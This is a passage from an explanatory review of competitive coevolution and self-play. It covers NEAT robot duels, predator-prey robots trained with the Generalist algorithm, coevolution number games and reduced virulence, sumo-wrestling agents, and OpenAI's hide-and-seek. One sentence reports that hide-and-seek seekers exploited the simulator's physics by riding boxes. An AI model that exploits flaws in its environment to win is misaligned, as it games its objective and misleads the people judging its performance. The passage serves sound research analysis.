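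The test filters out simple cycling. In rock, paper, scissors, a population that starts with rock reaches the second level with paper but can't reach a third, because scissors beats paper but loses to rock.

The 13 runs with growing networks reached an average of 15.15 levels, ranging from 11 to 19. Over the 500 generations, the dominant networks tripled their average number of connections and went from zero hidden nodes to an average of almost six. Growth was smooth for about 200 generations and then came in steps. Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute the steps to speciation. In their account, species with smaller networks could catch up for a while when another species was still tuning its new structure.

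NEAT only ever adds structure, so the networks might have grown even if larger networks played no better. To check, Stanley and Miikkulainen did five more runs, picking the winner of each game at random. These populations kept some networks much smaller than the dominant ones and some much larger. The researchers concluded that growth was not inevitable and that the dominant networks grew because added structure helped them win.

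The control shows that small networks could survive for 500 generations. It is weaker evidence that size helped, because the dominant networks were compared only with the smallest and largest networks in the random runs, and a network of average size would also fall between those limits. Comparing the dominant networks with the average size in those runs would have better tested whether they grew more than chance would predict.

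### Growing networks against fixed ones

To compare methods, Stanley and Miikkulainen took the highest dominant strategy from each run and tested it against the strategies in the dominance rankings of the growing runs. A growing run's own ranking did not count towards its score. A strategy that could beat every level up to the 13th out of 15 scored 13/15, or 86.7 per cent.

| Type of network | Runs | Connections | Average dominance levels | Average score | Equivalent generation of a growing run |
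|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 39 at the start | 15.2 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden nodes | 3 | 263 | 12.0 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, 5 hidden nodes | 7 | 144 | 13.0 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, design of the best growing network | 5 | 202 | 14.0 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Shrinking | 5 | 339 at the start | 23.2 | 57.3% | 56 |

The growing networks did significantly better than every alternative. The scores are better evidence of general skill than the number of levels, because none of these strategies had trained against the test opponents.

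The opponents all came from growing runs, though, which may have tilted the comparison. If growing networks tend to develop similar habits, champions from growing runs had practice against those habits that champions from fixed-size runs lacked. A full cross-test would also have scored the growing champions against the rankings from the fixed-size runs. Some direct contests still suggest that the growing networks' advantage is real. None of the champions with ten hidden nodes beat the top strategy of any growing run, and none of those with five hidden nodes beat the top strategies of the two best growing runs.

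The results fit the argument about tuning much better than the argument about overwriting. Of the fixed designs, the networks with 263 connections had the most room for extra skills, yet they did worst by a wide margin. The design with 202 connections came from the most successful growing run, whose champion scored 99.6 per cent. When evolution started with that design and random weights, the average was only 82.4 per cent. So the finished structure was not enough, and tuning a few weights before adding more evidently helped. Stanley and Miikkulainen also give this explanation, alongside their original one. The fixed networks also produced chains of 12 to 14 dominant strategies, which they could hardly have done by just cycling through the same strategies.

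The 40.4 per cent figure is the average of only three runs, which scored 29.1, 34.4 and 57.8 per cent. Small samples are risky because a single champion may represent its method badly. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) combined three training methods with two network designs and ran each combination three times. They then froze one controller from each run and let populations of these controllers compete for space and energy. In contests among all six combinations, the winner depended on the controllers and the surroundings, and the methods with the highest training scores did not win consistently. The comparison with five hidden nodes is more reliable because it uses seven runs, but the advantage of growth there is only 11 percentage points.

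### From following to ambushing

Stanley and Miikkulainen also traced how one species developed. They chose the species that produced the 17th dominant strategy in their third run, because its progress was typical and easy to follow.

At generation 100, its best network had no hidden nodes. The robot followed its opponent around and relied on chance to collide with it at a good moment, but it kept following even when it had less energy than the opponent, and it missed chances to eat. By generation 200, it had evolved to stop and rest when its energy was much lower than its opponent's, so that the opponent used up energy approaching it. This change came from a stronger inhibitory signal from the energy sensor and required no new structure.

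A new hidden node had appeared by generation 267. It came from a mating with another species, where evolution had already tuned it for several generations. The node let the robot switch abruptly to an all-out attack, so the robot no longer had to stay close to its opponent and could collect more food. The robot also kept its resting strategy. By generation 315, a second new node, between a sensor and the first one, had improved the timing of the attack, and the robot attacked only when it was sure to win.

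Generation 267 illustrates the researchers' prediction well, since the robot gained a skill and kept an old one. The resting strategy is a partial counterexample, because it was a substantial new skill that fitted into the smallest possible network.

The most impressive behavior came from a different run. With two pieces of food left, one robot rushed for the nearer piece while its opponent, the champion of generation 313, sat still. The waiting robot was closer to the last piece, reached it first and had more energy when the two met. The demo shows the same strategy, again by a champion of generation 313 against one of generation 210. But in 1,000 games with varied food, the later robot won 532 and lost 448. Against the champion of generation 95, it won 599 and lost 313. These improvements are real but much smaller than they appear from the single game.

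Margins were larger in the main experiments. Out of 288 games, a network one level above its opponent won about 50 more than the opponent did, and a network 15 levels above won about 200 more. If no games were drawn, a 200-game margin means the weaker network still won 44.

### What the tournament leaves out

The 13 growing runs produced 6,500 generation champions, and only 197 of them became dominant strategies. The tournament shows only that each of the other 97 per cent failed at least one comparison. The last dominant strategy appeared at generation 354 on average, so a typical run continued for almost 150 generations without producing another. During that time the populations could have been cycling, drifting, or slowly improving in ways that didn't satisfy the rule for dominance. They could also have cycled in the intervals between the appearance of one dominant strategy and the next.

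The rule excludes any champion that would complete a circle among the recorded strategies, so the finding is that such long chains exist, not that they never form a circle. The length of a chain is a poor guide to quality. The shrinking networks averaged 23.2 levels, far more than any other group, but each level was a small improvement, and they scored only 57.3 per cent against the growing runs.

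Miconi notes that a dominant strategy need not be better than its predecessors against all past opponents, let alone all possible ones. It has beaten a short list of earlier winners and might lose to an ordinary champion not on that list. Miconi thinks it reasonable to expect that dominant strategies will usually be better more broadly too, provided the space of strategies is not too chaotic. Miconi and Channon found an exception among their own simulated creatures, where several champions beat every opponent from their own run, but some of them did much worse than others against creatures from outside it.

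A more basic problem is that the tournament tests only one individual per generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that such methods reveal little about the population and cannot reliably detect the common failures of coevolution. They propose testing all members of one population against all members of the other and comparing the newest generation with the oldest one in memory. This takes far more computation, although sampling every few generations reduces the amount. It would probably have been impractical for Stanley and Miikkulainen, whose duels already took days.

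### Does growth preserve old skills?

NEAT can add structure without disturbing existing structure, but it does not protect the old structure from later mutations. In the duel experiments, 80 per cent of genomes had their weights mutated, with each weight either changed slightly or replaced with a random value. An old skill survives these mutations only if selection keeps removing the networks that lose it, and in the duel the archive provided that selection.

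In *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms*, Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues (2025) used NEAT to evolve controllers for groups of five simulated robots that collected boxes of a target colour. The target colour changed from time to time, and selection then considered only the new task. Some members of the population could still do the old task reasonably well, which helped the population readapt when that task came back. But the best individual at the new task forgot the old one catastrophically, and Leuzzi and colleagues had to change the selection process to reduce this forgetting. The experiment had no opponents, so it does not test the duel directly, but it does show that a network's ability to grow is not enough to preserve its skills. In the duel, the archive is probably a large part of what preserves them.

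How the opponents are chosen may also matter. Stanley and Miikkulainen took champions from different species partly to guarantee variety. But NEAT defines species by their genes, and two networks with different wiring can pose the same problem to an opponent. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, compared ways of choosing varied opponents for fixed-size networks in Pong and two pursuit games. Choosing them by their results against earlier opponents worked better than choosing them by how their play looked. In a cat-and-mouse game, the best cats typically won 56.7 per cent of their games when candidates were grouped by which opponents they did well and badly against, compared with 42.0 per cent when they were grouped by behavior. The study did not test genetic distance, but opponents that differ genetically, like those that behave differently,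 can still pose the same problem.

Separating populations can give a promising newcomer time to develop, but it can also protect a weaker population from competition. In *Niching Agents in The Core*, Parker, O'Connor and Asaro (2026) evolved ships for a space combat game in four separate quarters of a map, using fixed-length programs as controllers rather than neural networks. Ships from the two more open quarters beat visitors at home and also won as visitors, so the ships from the crowded quarters were not the best even on their own ground.

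Stanley and Miikkulainen's claim that a fixed design eventually sets a limit is harder to test, because a run may end long before reaching that limit. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025), which introduced the method that Anne and colleagues later refined, reports that the search spaces it used constrained open-ended discovery. But networks can escape cycling without growing. In the predator and prey experiments of *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, evolution changed only the connection weights, and all four training methods still produced global progress in the long term.

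## Long predator and prey runs that filter out short-lived gains

The most successful of those four methods, the Generalist algorithm, is the only one that keeps no archive. Simione and Nolfi (2019) introduced it in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. They designed it to remove what they call opportunistic variations, mutations that make an agent better against its current opponents but worse against others. They argued that an archive was not enough because agents could overfit to it, and they cited the 1998 robots that performed worse with one.

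### Holding back most of the opponents

The Generalist algorithm applies a remedy from ordinary machine learning to opponents. People who train a network on a fixed set of examples usually keep some back as a validation set. If the network keeps improving on the training examples but gets worse on the validation set, it is fitting peculiarities of the training examples.

In the 2019 version each population has 80 members, and one side stands still while the other evolves. When it is the predators' turn, a phase goes like this:

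1. Sort the 80 prey into ten groups of eight, according to which predators they do well and badly against. The best prey of each group becomes a training opponent.
2. For each training opponent, pick the predator that scores highest against it.
3. Evolve copies of these ten predators for 100 generations. In each generation every predator has one mutated offspring, which replaces it if it does at least as well against the ten training opponents.
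4. Test the ten evolved predators against all 80 prey, including the 70 that took no part in training.
5. Rank them together with the original 80 predators, and keep the best 80.

The next phase starts with a new choice of agents and opponents, and every 500 generations the two sides swap roles.

Suppose a predator's score rises by 0.2 against each of the ten training opponents and falls by 0.05 against each of the other 70. Under ordinary selection, that would be a clear success. But its average score over all 80 prey changes by (10 × 0.2 − 70 × 0.05) / 80, or about −0.02, so it ranks below its parent. The actual ranking also gives more weight to results against prey that do well on average, which helps preserve predators that can handle strong opponents.

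The 70 held-back prey differ from a validation set, which is supposed to stay out of training, because they help decide which predators survive and some become training opponents in the next phase. The prey also belong to a single population, so they may share weaknesses. Simione and Nolfi accept that success against a limited number of validation opponents does not guarantee global progress. They rely on the biologist Andreas Wagner's argument that the number of solutions that work under many conditions falls exponentially as more conditions are added. They therefore reason that a strategy that copes with enough different opponents is likely to be general.

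### Progress over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi tried the algorithm on simulated robots 17 centimetres wide in a square arena three metres across. Both predators and prey had cameras that covered every direction, and recurrent connections gave their networks some memory. The robots also had simulated fatigue, which lowered their top speed if they had moved a lot in the past 20 seconds. Each contest lasted up to 100 seconds.

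To find out what the filter contributed, they ran three versions of the algorithm five times each, for 150,000 generations. The standard version worked as described. A simplified version still held opponents back, but it trained agents against the ten highest-scoring opponents rather than ten varied ones and ranked them on their unweighted average. The plain version had no filter, and all 80 agents evolved at once, each scored against all 80 opponents.

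| Version | Historical progress up to generation | Global progress up to generation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 (predators), 140,000 (prey) | 80,000 (predators), 120,000 (prey) |
| Simplified | 140,000 (both) | 90,000 (predators), 110,000 (prey) |
| Plain | None | None |

To test for historical progress, Simione and Nolfi checked whether agents did better against older opponents than against their contemporaries. To test for global progress, they had agents from different generations play the opponents of generation 150,000, which none of the earlier agents had met. Predators of generation 80,000 did significantly better against these final prey than predators of generation 30,000 did. Prey of generation 120,000 did significantly better against the final predators than prey of generation 70,000 did.

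Because there were only five runs, a difference had to be large to count as significant, and the table doesn't establish that improvement was steady up to generation 80,000 and then stopped. Even the predators of generation 140,000 were significantly better only than those of generation 30,000 and earlier, so the test can't show whether predators improved after generation 40,000. The historical comparison better shows the size of the change. The final predators scored about 0.25 against their contemporaries and about 0.6 against prey of generation 10,000, on a scale where 0 means that the prey always escaped.

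The plain version produced agents that beat the random networks of generation 0, but it showed no historical or global progress after the first 10,000 generations. A long run is evidently not enough for an arms race. Good senses are not enough either. In 1998, giving the prey a camera was enough to sustain an arms race for much of a 100-generation run, but here the plain version stalled even though every robot could see in all directions.

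The opponents of generation 150,000 came from the same runs as the agents they tested, so Miconi's objection to judging general skill from a single run applies. In a cross-test that partly addresses this objection, predators and prey from the standard version both did significantly better against opponents from the other two versions than against opponents from their own.

The filter may not account for all of the progress. At most ten of the 80 agents on the evolving side could be newcomers at the end of a phase, so the populations changed slowly and older strategies could persist in them, much as they would in an archive. In the plain version, everything could change at once. Simione and Nolfi cite evidence that agents do better when their surroundings change at a moderate rate. They did not run a version with the same slow turnover but no held-back opponents, which would have shown how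 much of the progress came from the filter and how much from the slow turnover.

### Did better robots behave in more complex ways?

Simione and Nolfi also asked whether the robots' behavior grew more complex as they improved. Their measure was the average change in a robot's intended movement from one time step to the next:

c = Σ (|vₜ − vₜ₋₁| + |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|) / 2s

Here v is the intended forward or backward speed, r the intended turning speed, and s the number of time steps. A predator that drives in a steady circle scores close to zero, while one that keeps reversing to block the prey's escape routes scores much higher.

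In the standard version, complexity rose significantly until generation 90,000. Its correlation with performance against the final opponents was 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. In the plain version, complexity didn't rise and the correlations were close to zero.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that both rise during a run will correlate, whatever the cause. The complexity measure would also give a high score to a robot that merely jittered. The comparison with the plain version is more informative, because those robots had just as many generations to develop complicated habits and did not. Some improvements made behavior simpler or left it as complex as before, but improvements that added complexity were more common. Prey learned, among other skills, to flee both forwards and backwards and to choose the direction that suited the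 situation.

In another experiment, Simione and Nolfi put a cylinder in the middle of the arena, tall enough to hide one robot from the other. The standard and simplified versions again made progress, at a similar rate, and the plain version again did not. This agrees with the weak effect found for richer arenas in 1998. However, they also raised the predators' top speed to match the prey's, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacle.

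### Four methods with the same budget

Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared the Generalist with three archive methods in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. The robots and arena were much the same as in 2019, but the controllers were LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which are recurrent networks whose internal units can retain information over many time steps. Each network had 23 inputs, 25 internal units and two outputs.

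The predator's score depended on how quickly it caught the prey:

F(predator) = (N − C) / N

F(prey) = 1 − F(predator)

N is the maximum length of a contest (1,000 time steps), and C is the step at which the predator touches the prey. A capture at step 300 gives the predator 0.7 and the prey 0.3. Unlike the win-or-lose scoring used in 1998, this scoring distinguishes a quick capture from a late one.

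All four methods adjusted the weights by testing 40 altered copies of a parent network in each generation. Each copy had ten contests against ten different opponents. The methods differed mainly in how they chose those opponents.

- **Archive:** The ten opponents are a random draw from a store of all past champions, as in the 1998 archive experiments.
- **Maxsolve\*:** The store holds at most 25,000 agents. Once it is full, the algorithm deletes one dominated agent per generation. An agent is dominated if some other stored agent does at least as well, on average, against the opponents of each of ten successive periods of the run.
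- **Archive\*:** Ten parents on each side evolve separately but feed one shared store, which should make the stored opponents more varied.
- **Generalist:** There are 80 parents on each side and no store. Every 20 generations, the algorithm copies ten randomly chosen parents and trains the copies against the ten opponents that do best against those parents. It then tests the copies on all 80 opponents, and the best of them replace the worst parents if they outperform them.

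Maxsolve\* is a variation on Edwin De Jong's 2005 MaxSolve algorithm. The original rule for deleting agents assumes a transitive game, in which an agent that beats B also beats every agent B beats. Nolfi and Pagliuca replaced it with a rule based on averages because pursuit and evasion is not transitive.

Each method had ten runs of 75 billion time steps, or at least 75 million contests per run. The Generalist's extra tests counted towards those time steps. Archive\* divided the same number of steps among ten parents on each side, so each parent got roughly a tenth of the training that a parent got under Archive.

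### Which robots were best?

Nolfi and Pagliuca took one champion predator and one champion prey from the last 40 generations of each run. All 40 predators then played all 40 prey.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist champions, both predators and prey, were significantly better than those of every other method. Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods, and two of the Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators. Almost all of these contests were between robots from different runs.

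Archive\* was significantly better than Archive, while Maxsolve\* was not. The paper also concludes that Archive\* outperforms Maxsolve\*, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although Archive\* did better on average, neither of the two cross-tests between them reached the paper's threshold for significance.

The Maxsolve\* result bears on Nolfi and Floreano's suspicion that archives fail because weak early opponents take up too many of the contests. A generation of the Archive or Maxsolve\* method takes at most 800,000 time steps for both sides combined, so a run lasted more than 90,000 generations. By then Maxsolve\* must have discarded most of the agents it had stored, yet it still gained little. Perhaps its rule deleted the wrong agents, or perhaps weak opponents were not the main problem. Archive\* deleted nothing and did better, which suggests that variety mattered more. Some self-play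 systems draw difficult opponents more often than easy ones, but none of the three archive methods did.

Nolfi and Pagliuca also ran cross-tests between pairs of methods, using this measure:

c₁₂ = average over all i and j of [F(agent i of method 1 | opponent j of method 2) − F(agent i of method 1 | opponent j of method 1)]

The vertical bar means "against", and both i and j run over the ten champions of a method. A positive value favours method 1. (The equation in the paper has the two terms the other way round and adds up the contests without averaging them, but the values and the explanation in its table fit only this version.)

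The measure is easy to misread because it compares the same agents' scores against two sets of opponents, so it reflects differences between the opponents. Generalist predators scored 0.12 more against Archive prey than against Generalist prey. The paper's table lists this number under predators, but it means that the Generalist prey were harder to catch. Likewise, the 0.27 listed under prey means that the Generalist predators were better than the Archive predators. The contests among all 40 champions avoid this confusion because every predator faces the same prey.

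### Progress with and without setbacks

The paper's abstract reports that all four methods led to global progress in the long term, but also that only the Generalist could produce global progress during evolution. These two claims seem to conflict.

The master tournament explains the difference. Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and tested robots from each phase against opponents from all the others. With every method, later robots usually did better than earlier ones against opponents from future phases. With the three archive methods, however, the robots got worse in some phases. Hypothetical scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, would show long-term progress despite the drop in the third phase. The Generalist was the only method that produced improvement throughout the run.

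The setbacks also show in how the final robots performed against earlier opponents. The final Generalist robots did steadily better against older opponents, all the way back to the start of the run. The final Archive and Maxsolve\* robots did so only over the four preceding phases. Some opponents from further back were no easier than more recent ones, as one would expect if the robots had partly lost the ability to beat them.

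These results are averages over ten runs, so a single Generalist run may well have had setbacks that don't show in the average. The evidence about individual phases also comes only from tests against opponents from the same run.

There is also no plain version, like the one that failed in 2019, for comparison. The training algorithm has momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps. Nolfi and Pagliuca expected this to help robots stay effective against opponents from previous generations. If it does, some of the progress may have come from the training algorithm rather than the choice of opponents.

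### The predator that spun on the spot

Champions with high averages still failed against some opponents. The eighth Generalist predator was generally effective, but one champion prey made it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. Another prey, from the Archive\* method, defeated a predator by circling it anticlockwise, which repeatedly triggered the same easily avoided attack.

The spinning predator is the more worrying of the two. It was the champion of the eighth run and the prey was the champion of the seventh, so the prey's trick worked even though neither had trained against the other. A prey trained against this predator would presumably find such weaknesses more often.

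Nolfi and Pagliuca report that the champions were rarely fooled in this way. That is good enough for their goal of a high average score, since one prey that fools a champion hardly changes the average, but it does not protect against the worst case.

It is also unclear how far the Generalist's advantage extends beyond this task. Both studies used pursuit and evasion with much the same simulated robots, and Nolfi took part in both. The networks were small, with 442 adjustable numbers in the 2019 controllers and about 5,000 in a standard LSTM of the size used later. Testing each candidate against 80 opponents is practical with networks and contests like these, but would be much harder where a single contest takes a lot of computation. Nolfi and Pagliuca leave for future work whether the results hold in other competitive settings and whether progress could continue without limit. Ten phases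 of improvement within a fixed budget can't answer the second question, since a process slowly approaching a ceiling would look the same.

### Keeping the sides in balance

In both studies, the experimenters set the top wheel speed before evolution began, at 10 radians per second for prey and 8.5 for predators, to keep either side from reaching the maximum or minimum score. Without some such balance, disengagement could have stopped the runs with or without the filter.

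Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, invented a set of number games that make failures like this easy to study. In the simplest game, each player is a number, and the higher number wins. The experimenter can therefore see how good the players are, while selection depends only on the results of contests.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, used a version with two populations of 25 players. Each player was a string of 100 bits, all zeros at first, and its number was the count of ones. When mutations on both sides were equally likely to produce ones and zeros, both populations climbed to 100. The researchers then favoured one side by making three-quarters of its mutations produce a one, against a quarter for the other side. Both populations reached about 50 by generation 150. After that, every player on the favoured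 side beat every opponent, and selection stopped working. The losers drifted down towards 25 and the winners towards 75. Disengagement therefore hurt the winners too, because they never reached the 100 they had achieved in the balanced contest.

Other number games give each player more than one number. Suppose each player has two, and the contest goes to the player with the higher value on whichever number differs most. A player with (80, 20) beats an opponent with (40, 25) because their first numbers are further apart. Against opponents like this, the player's second number doesn't affect its score and can decay. The player then loses to an opponent with (75, 70), because the second numbers decide that contest. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this overspecialisation, links it to overfitting, and compares it to tennis players who learn to beat slow opponents by hitting harder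 and harder while their accuracy and stamina decline.

If the *smallest* difference decides instead, the game becomes intransitive: (10, 40) beats (30, 35) and (30, 35) beats (15, 25), both on the second number, but (15, 25) beats (10, 40) on the first. Populations can still cycle, even though higher numbers are always better in this game.

### Rewarding opponents that sometimes lose

The robots' speeds stayed fixed throughout a run, but one side may gain an advantage halfway through. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, proposed changing the scoring instead. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not live long enough to reproduce. In their terms the side with the advantage is the parasite, and its members no longer get the highest score for winning every contest. They called the method moderated virulence, and it is now better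 known as reduced virulence. A parasite's score for selection is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is its number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite in its generation. The virulence λ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the score peaks when x equals λ. With λ at 0.75, a parasite that wins as often as the best one scores 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625, or about 0.89. A parasite with three-quarters as many wins scores 1.

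| Wins relative to the best parasite (x) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With λ at 1, more wins always mean a higher score, as in ordinary coevolution. Lower values favour parasites that some hosts can beat, which makes it possible to tell which hosts are better. The method has to take effect early, because once every parasite wins every contest, they all have the same x and so get the same score.

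Cartlidge and Bullock tested it in the game of counting ones. With λ at 1, the populations disengaged between generations 250 and 500 of a typical run. The researchers repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250, and the populations stayed engaged.

In a second game, hosts tried to match the parasites' bits. Parasites with many ones usually tested the hosts on ones, and parasites with many zeros tested them on zeros. Ordinary coevolution cycled, as the hosts specialised first in one and then in the other. Making hosts that beat the same parasite share the reward, a standard technique for preserving variety, stopped the cycling but split the hosts into two groups of specialists, each unable to meet half of the challenges. In this game, variety in the population did not give its members general skill. With λ at 0.5 and no sharing, the hosts became generalists.

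However, if λ is too low, opponents are too gentle, and the populations stay well matched but settle below the best possible level. Cartlidge and Bullock thought that λ would have to change constantly during a run, but at the time they had no successful way to adjust it automatically. A later method raises or lowers λ in each generation according to how often the population wins.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared the automatic adjustment of λ with a simpler method of their own. Whenever the gap between the sides widens, their method replaces some of the leading side's best members with its worst, and some of the trailing side's worst with its best. It kept the populations engaged in every trial for 38 of 50 combinations of mutation bias, compared with 12 for the automatic adjustment. But it was no better at finding the optimum, which each method reached in every trial for 18 combinations.

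## Wrestling and hide-and-seek agents trained by self-play

Evolution uses little of the information in each contest. Nolfi and Floreano's predators could drive for hundreds of time steps, but selection depended only on whether they had caught the prey, not on which movements had helped. Reinforcement learning by gradient descent uses much more of what happens in a contest, which has made it practical to train larger networks that control bodies with many joints.

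### Adjusting a network action by action

In this field a controller is usually called a policy. It gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks one at random accordingly. After a batch of contests, the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected in that situation, which is called the action's advantage. It then shifts all the weights a little, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The direction of the shift is

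g = E[Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, Aₜ is the advantage, and E is the average over the batch. The gradient ∇ is the change in the weights that raises the probability fastest. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a typical limit of 0.2, making a successful action more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not further increase the objective that PPO maximises.

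The opponent is still part of the environment, and it still changes. An action's advantage depends on the opponents in the batch, so the gradient leads towards local progress, just as selection does. It can also lead in circles. In the two-strategy predator and prey game, let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that both are zero at the equal mix. The predators' score is then 0.5 + 0.3xy. If both sides take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the updates are

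x → x + 1.2ηy

y → y − 1.2ηx

Each step multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the equal mix, by 1 + 1.44η², so the two sides slowly spiral away from this equilibrium. Small steps make the cycling smoother than sudden switches between pure strategies would, but they don't stop it.

### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies in four games. The bodies were a four-legged "ant" with 8 driven joints and a humanoid with 17. In sumo, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. In another game, two agents raced past each other to opposite goals. The agents had different roles in the remaining two games, with a blocker trying to stop a runner in one and a goalkeeper facing a penalty kicker in the other.

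Agents usually gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing, but a humanoid that moves at random falls over long before it can win. The researchers therefore began by rewarding agents at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, and phased out this reward over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. Agents that kept it throughout did worse, and the wrestlers among them just stood up and moved to the centre of the ring.

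With the reward faded out, the agents developed moves that nobody had specifically rewarded. Runners learned to duck under a blocker's raised arms, and kickers to feint before shooting. One wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged.

### How old should the opponents be?

When both sides trained against each other's latest version, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues got more stable training by drawing opponents at random from older versions. They compared four ways of doing this by having the resulting sumo agents wrestle each other.

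| Opponents used in training | Humanoid's average win rate | Ant's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions so far | 35% | 50% |

The averages are against agents from the other three methods, so this is a cross-test. It also varies the share of recent opponents, which Nolfi and Floreano had not done when they suggested that weak old opponents make an archive less useful. The humanoid results fit their suggestion. Early humanoids could not stand, so later ones learned little from facing them, and sampling opponents from the most recent half of the history worked much better than sampling from all of it. Ants did best with the whole history, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because even an untrained ant is a decent opponent in a small ring.

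The comparison seems to rest on one trained agent per method and body, though, and the researchers noticed that different random starts often led to different behaviors. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later compared training against the latest, the best and random past opponents in RoboSumo, a similar wrestling game. When agents trained by these three methods played each other, every win rate was between 49 and 51 per cent. Training against the latest opponent is therefore not always worse, and how much the choice of opponent matters probably depends on the bodies and the game.

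Training against old opponents from the same run also doesn't prevent overfitting. After very long training, Bansal and colleagues found policies that did well against particular types of opponent but did not generalise, for example to opponents trained from a different random start. Win rates oscillated as each side adapted to the other. To reduce overfitting, they trained three policies together and drew each one's opponents from the current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from such a pool did significantly better than the best of three humanoids trained separately, but pooling made little difference for ants.

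The policy chosen as the best in each group was the one with the highest recent training reward, which is a doubtful measure here. A separately trained policy earns its reward against its own past versions, so the highest reward may come from the run with the weakest opponents.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a humanoid wrestler without an opponent, hitting it with simulated gusts of wind, which it had never encountered in training. Under the weakest gusts, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained to walk. Under the strongest, it averaged 123 steps, compared with the walker's 95. The wrestler's balance clearly carried over to a new situation, but the walker had never trained against pushes, so the comparison doesn't show that competition is the best way to learn balance.

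### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Two years later, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) reported a much longer sequence of counter-strategies. Teams of hiders and seekers trained in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps, where they could move objects and lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents got no reward for touching objects. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

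1. At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build a shelter from boxes and lock it.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the shelter and climb over.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to put the ramps out of use before the seekers could move.
5. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter.
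6. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well before building.

In the fifth stage, agents exploited the simulator's physics, which let them push a box while standing on it. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

In a test of training speed, agents in the standard set-up needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach the fourth stage, which took 34 hours on OpenAI's computers. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience did not reach it in the time allowed. Agents also went through fewer stages when the researchers varied the arena less between games. Similarly, richer surroundings modestly benefited the 1998 robots, although that benefit was measured by tournament scores.

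### Did the agents learn anything general?

Unlike the predators and prey that kept returning to old strategies, the hide-and-seek agents seem to have accumulated skills over the six stages. The final hiders still built shelters and had added new precautions. But these behaviors alone do not show whether the final hiders would beat the seekers of every earlier stage, or how well they would do against seekers from another run.

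OpenAI acknowledges in its post about the experiment that reward cannot settle this, which is the Red Queen problem again. Ratings based on games against earlier versions are more reliable, but they don't distinguish new skills from refinements of old ones. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the agents five other tasks that tested memory, counting and building. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with two other groups. One group started from scratch, and the other had first explored the arena with a "curiosity" reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

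The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tasks. They did not do better at building a shelter, although the hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had learned skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse in other tasks.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents from different stages. Memory improved as training went on, but skill at manipulating objects was unrelated to stage, and the ability to count objects appeared and then faded.

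These tests measure whether skills are useful outside the game, which is different from global progress. A hider could beat every seeker ever trained and still be slow to learn a building task. The modest transfer results therefore limit claims about general ability, but they don't show how the agents would do against unfamiliar opponents. Baker and colleagues also thought that the arena as it stood would probably not produce a seventh stage.

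### An attacker that designs the enemy

In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), an attacker creates the challenges that four defenders face. The defenders stand at the bottom of a grid with ten lanes and try to survive as long as possible while the attacker sends units down the lanes. The attacker chooses each unit's health, speed, damage and other traits, and stronger units use more of its energy. Hill trained both sides with PPO for only 500 games on a laptop and averaged the results over 100 runs.

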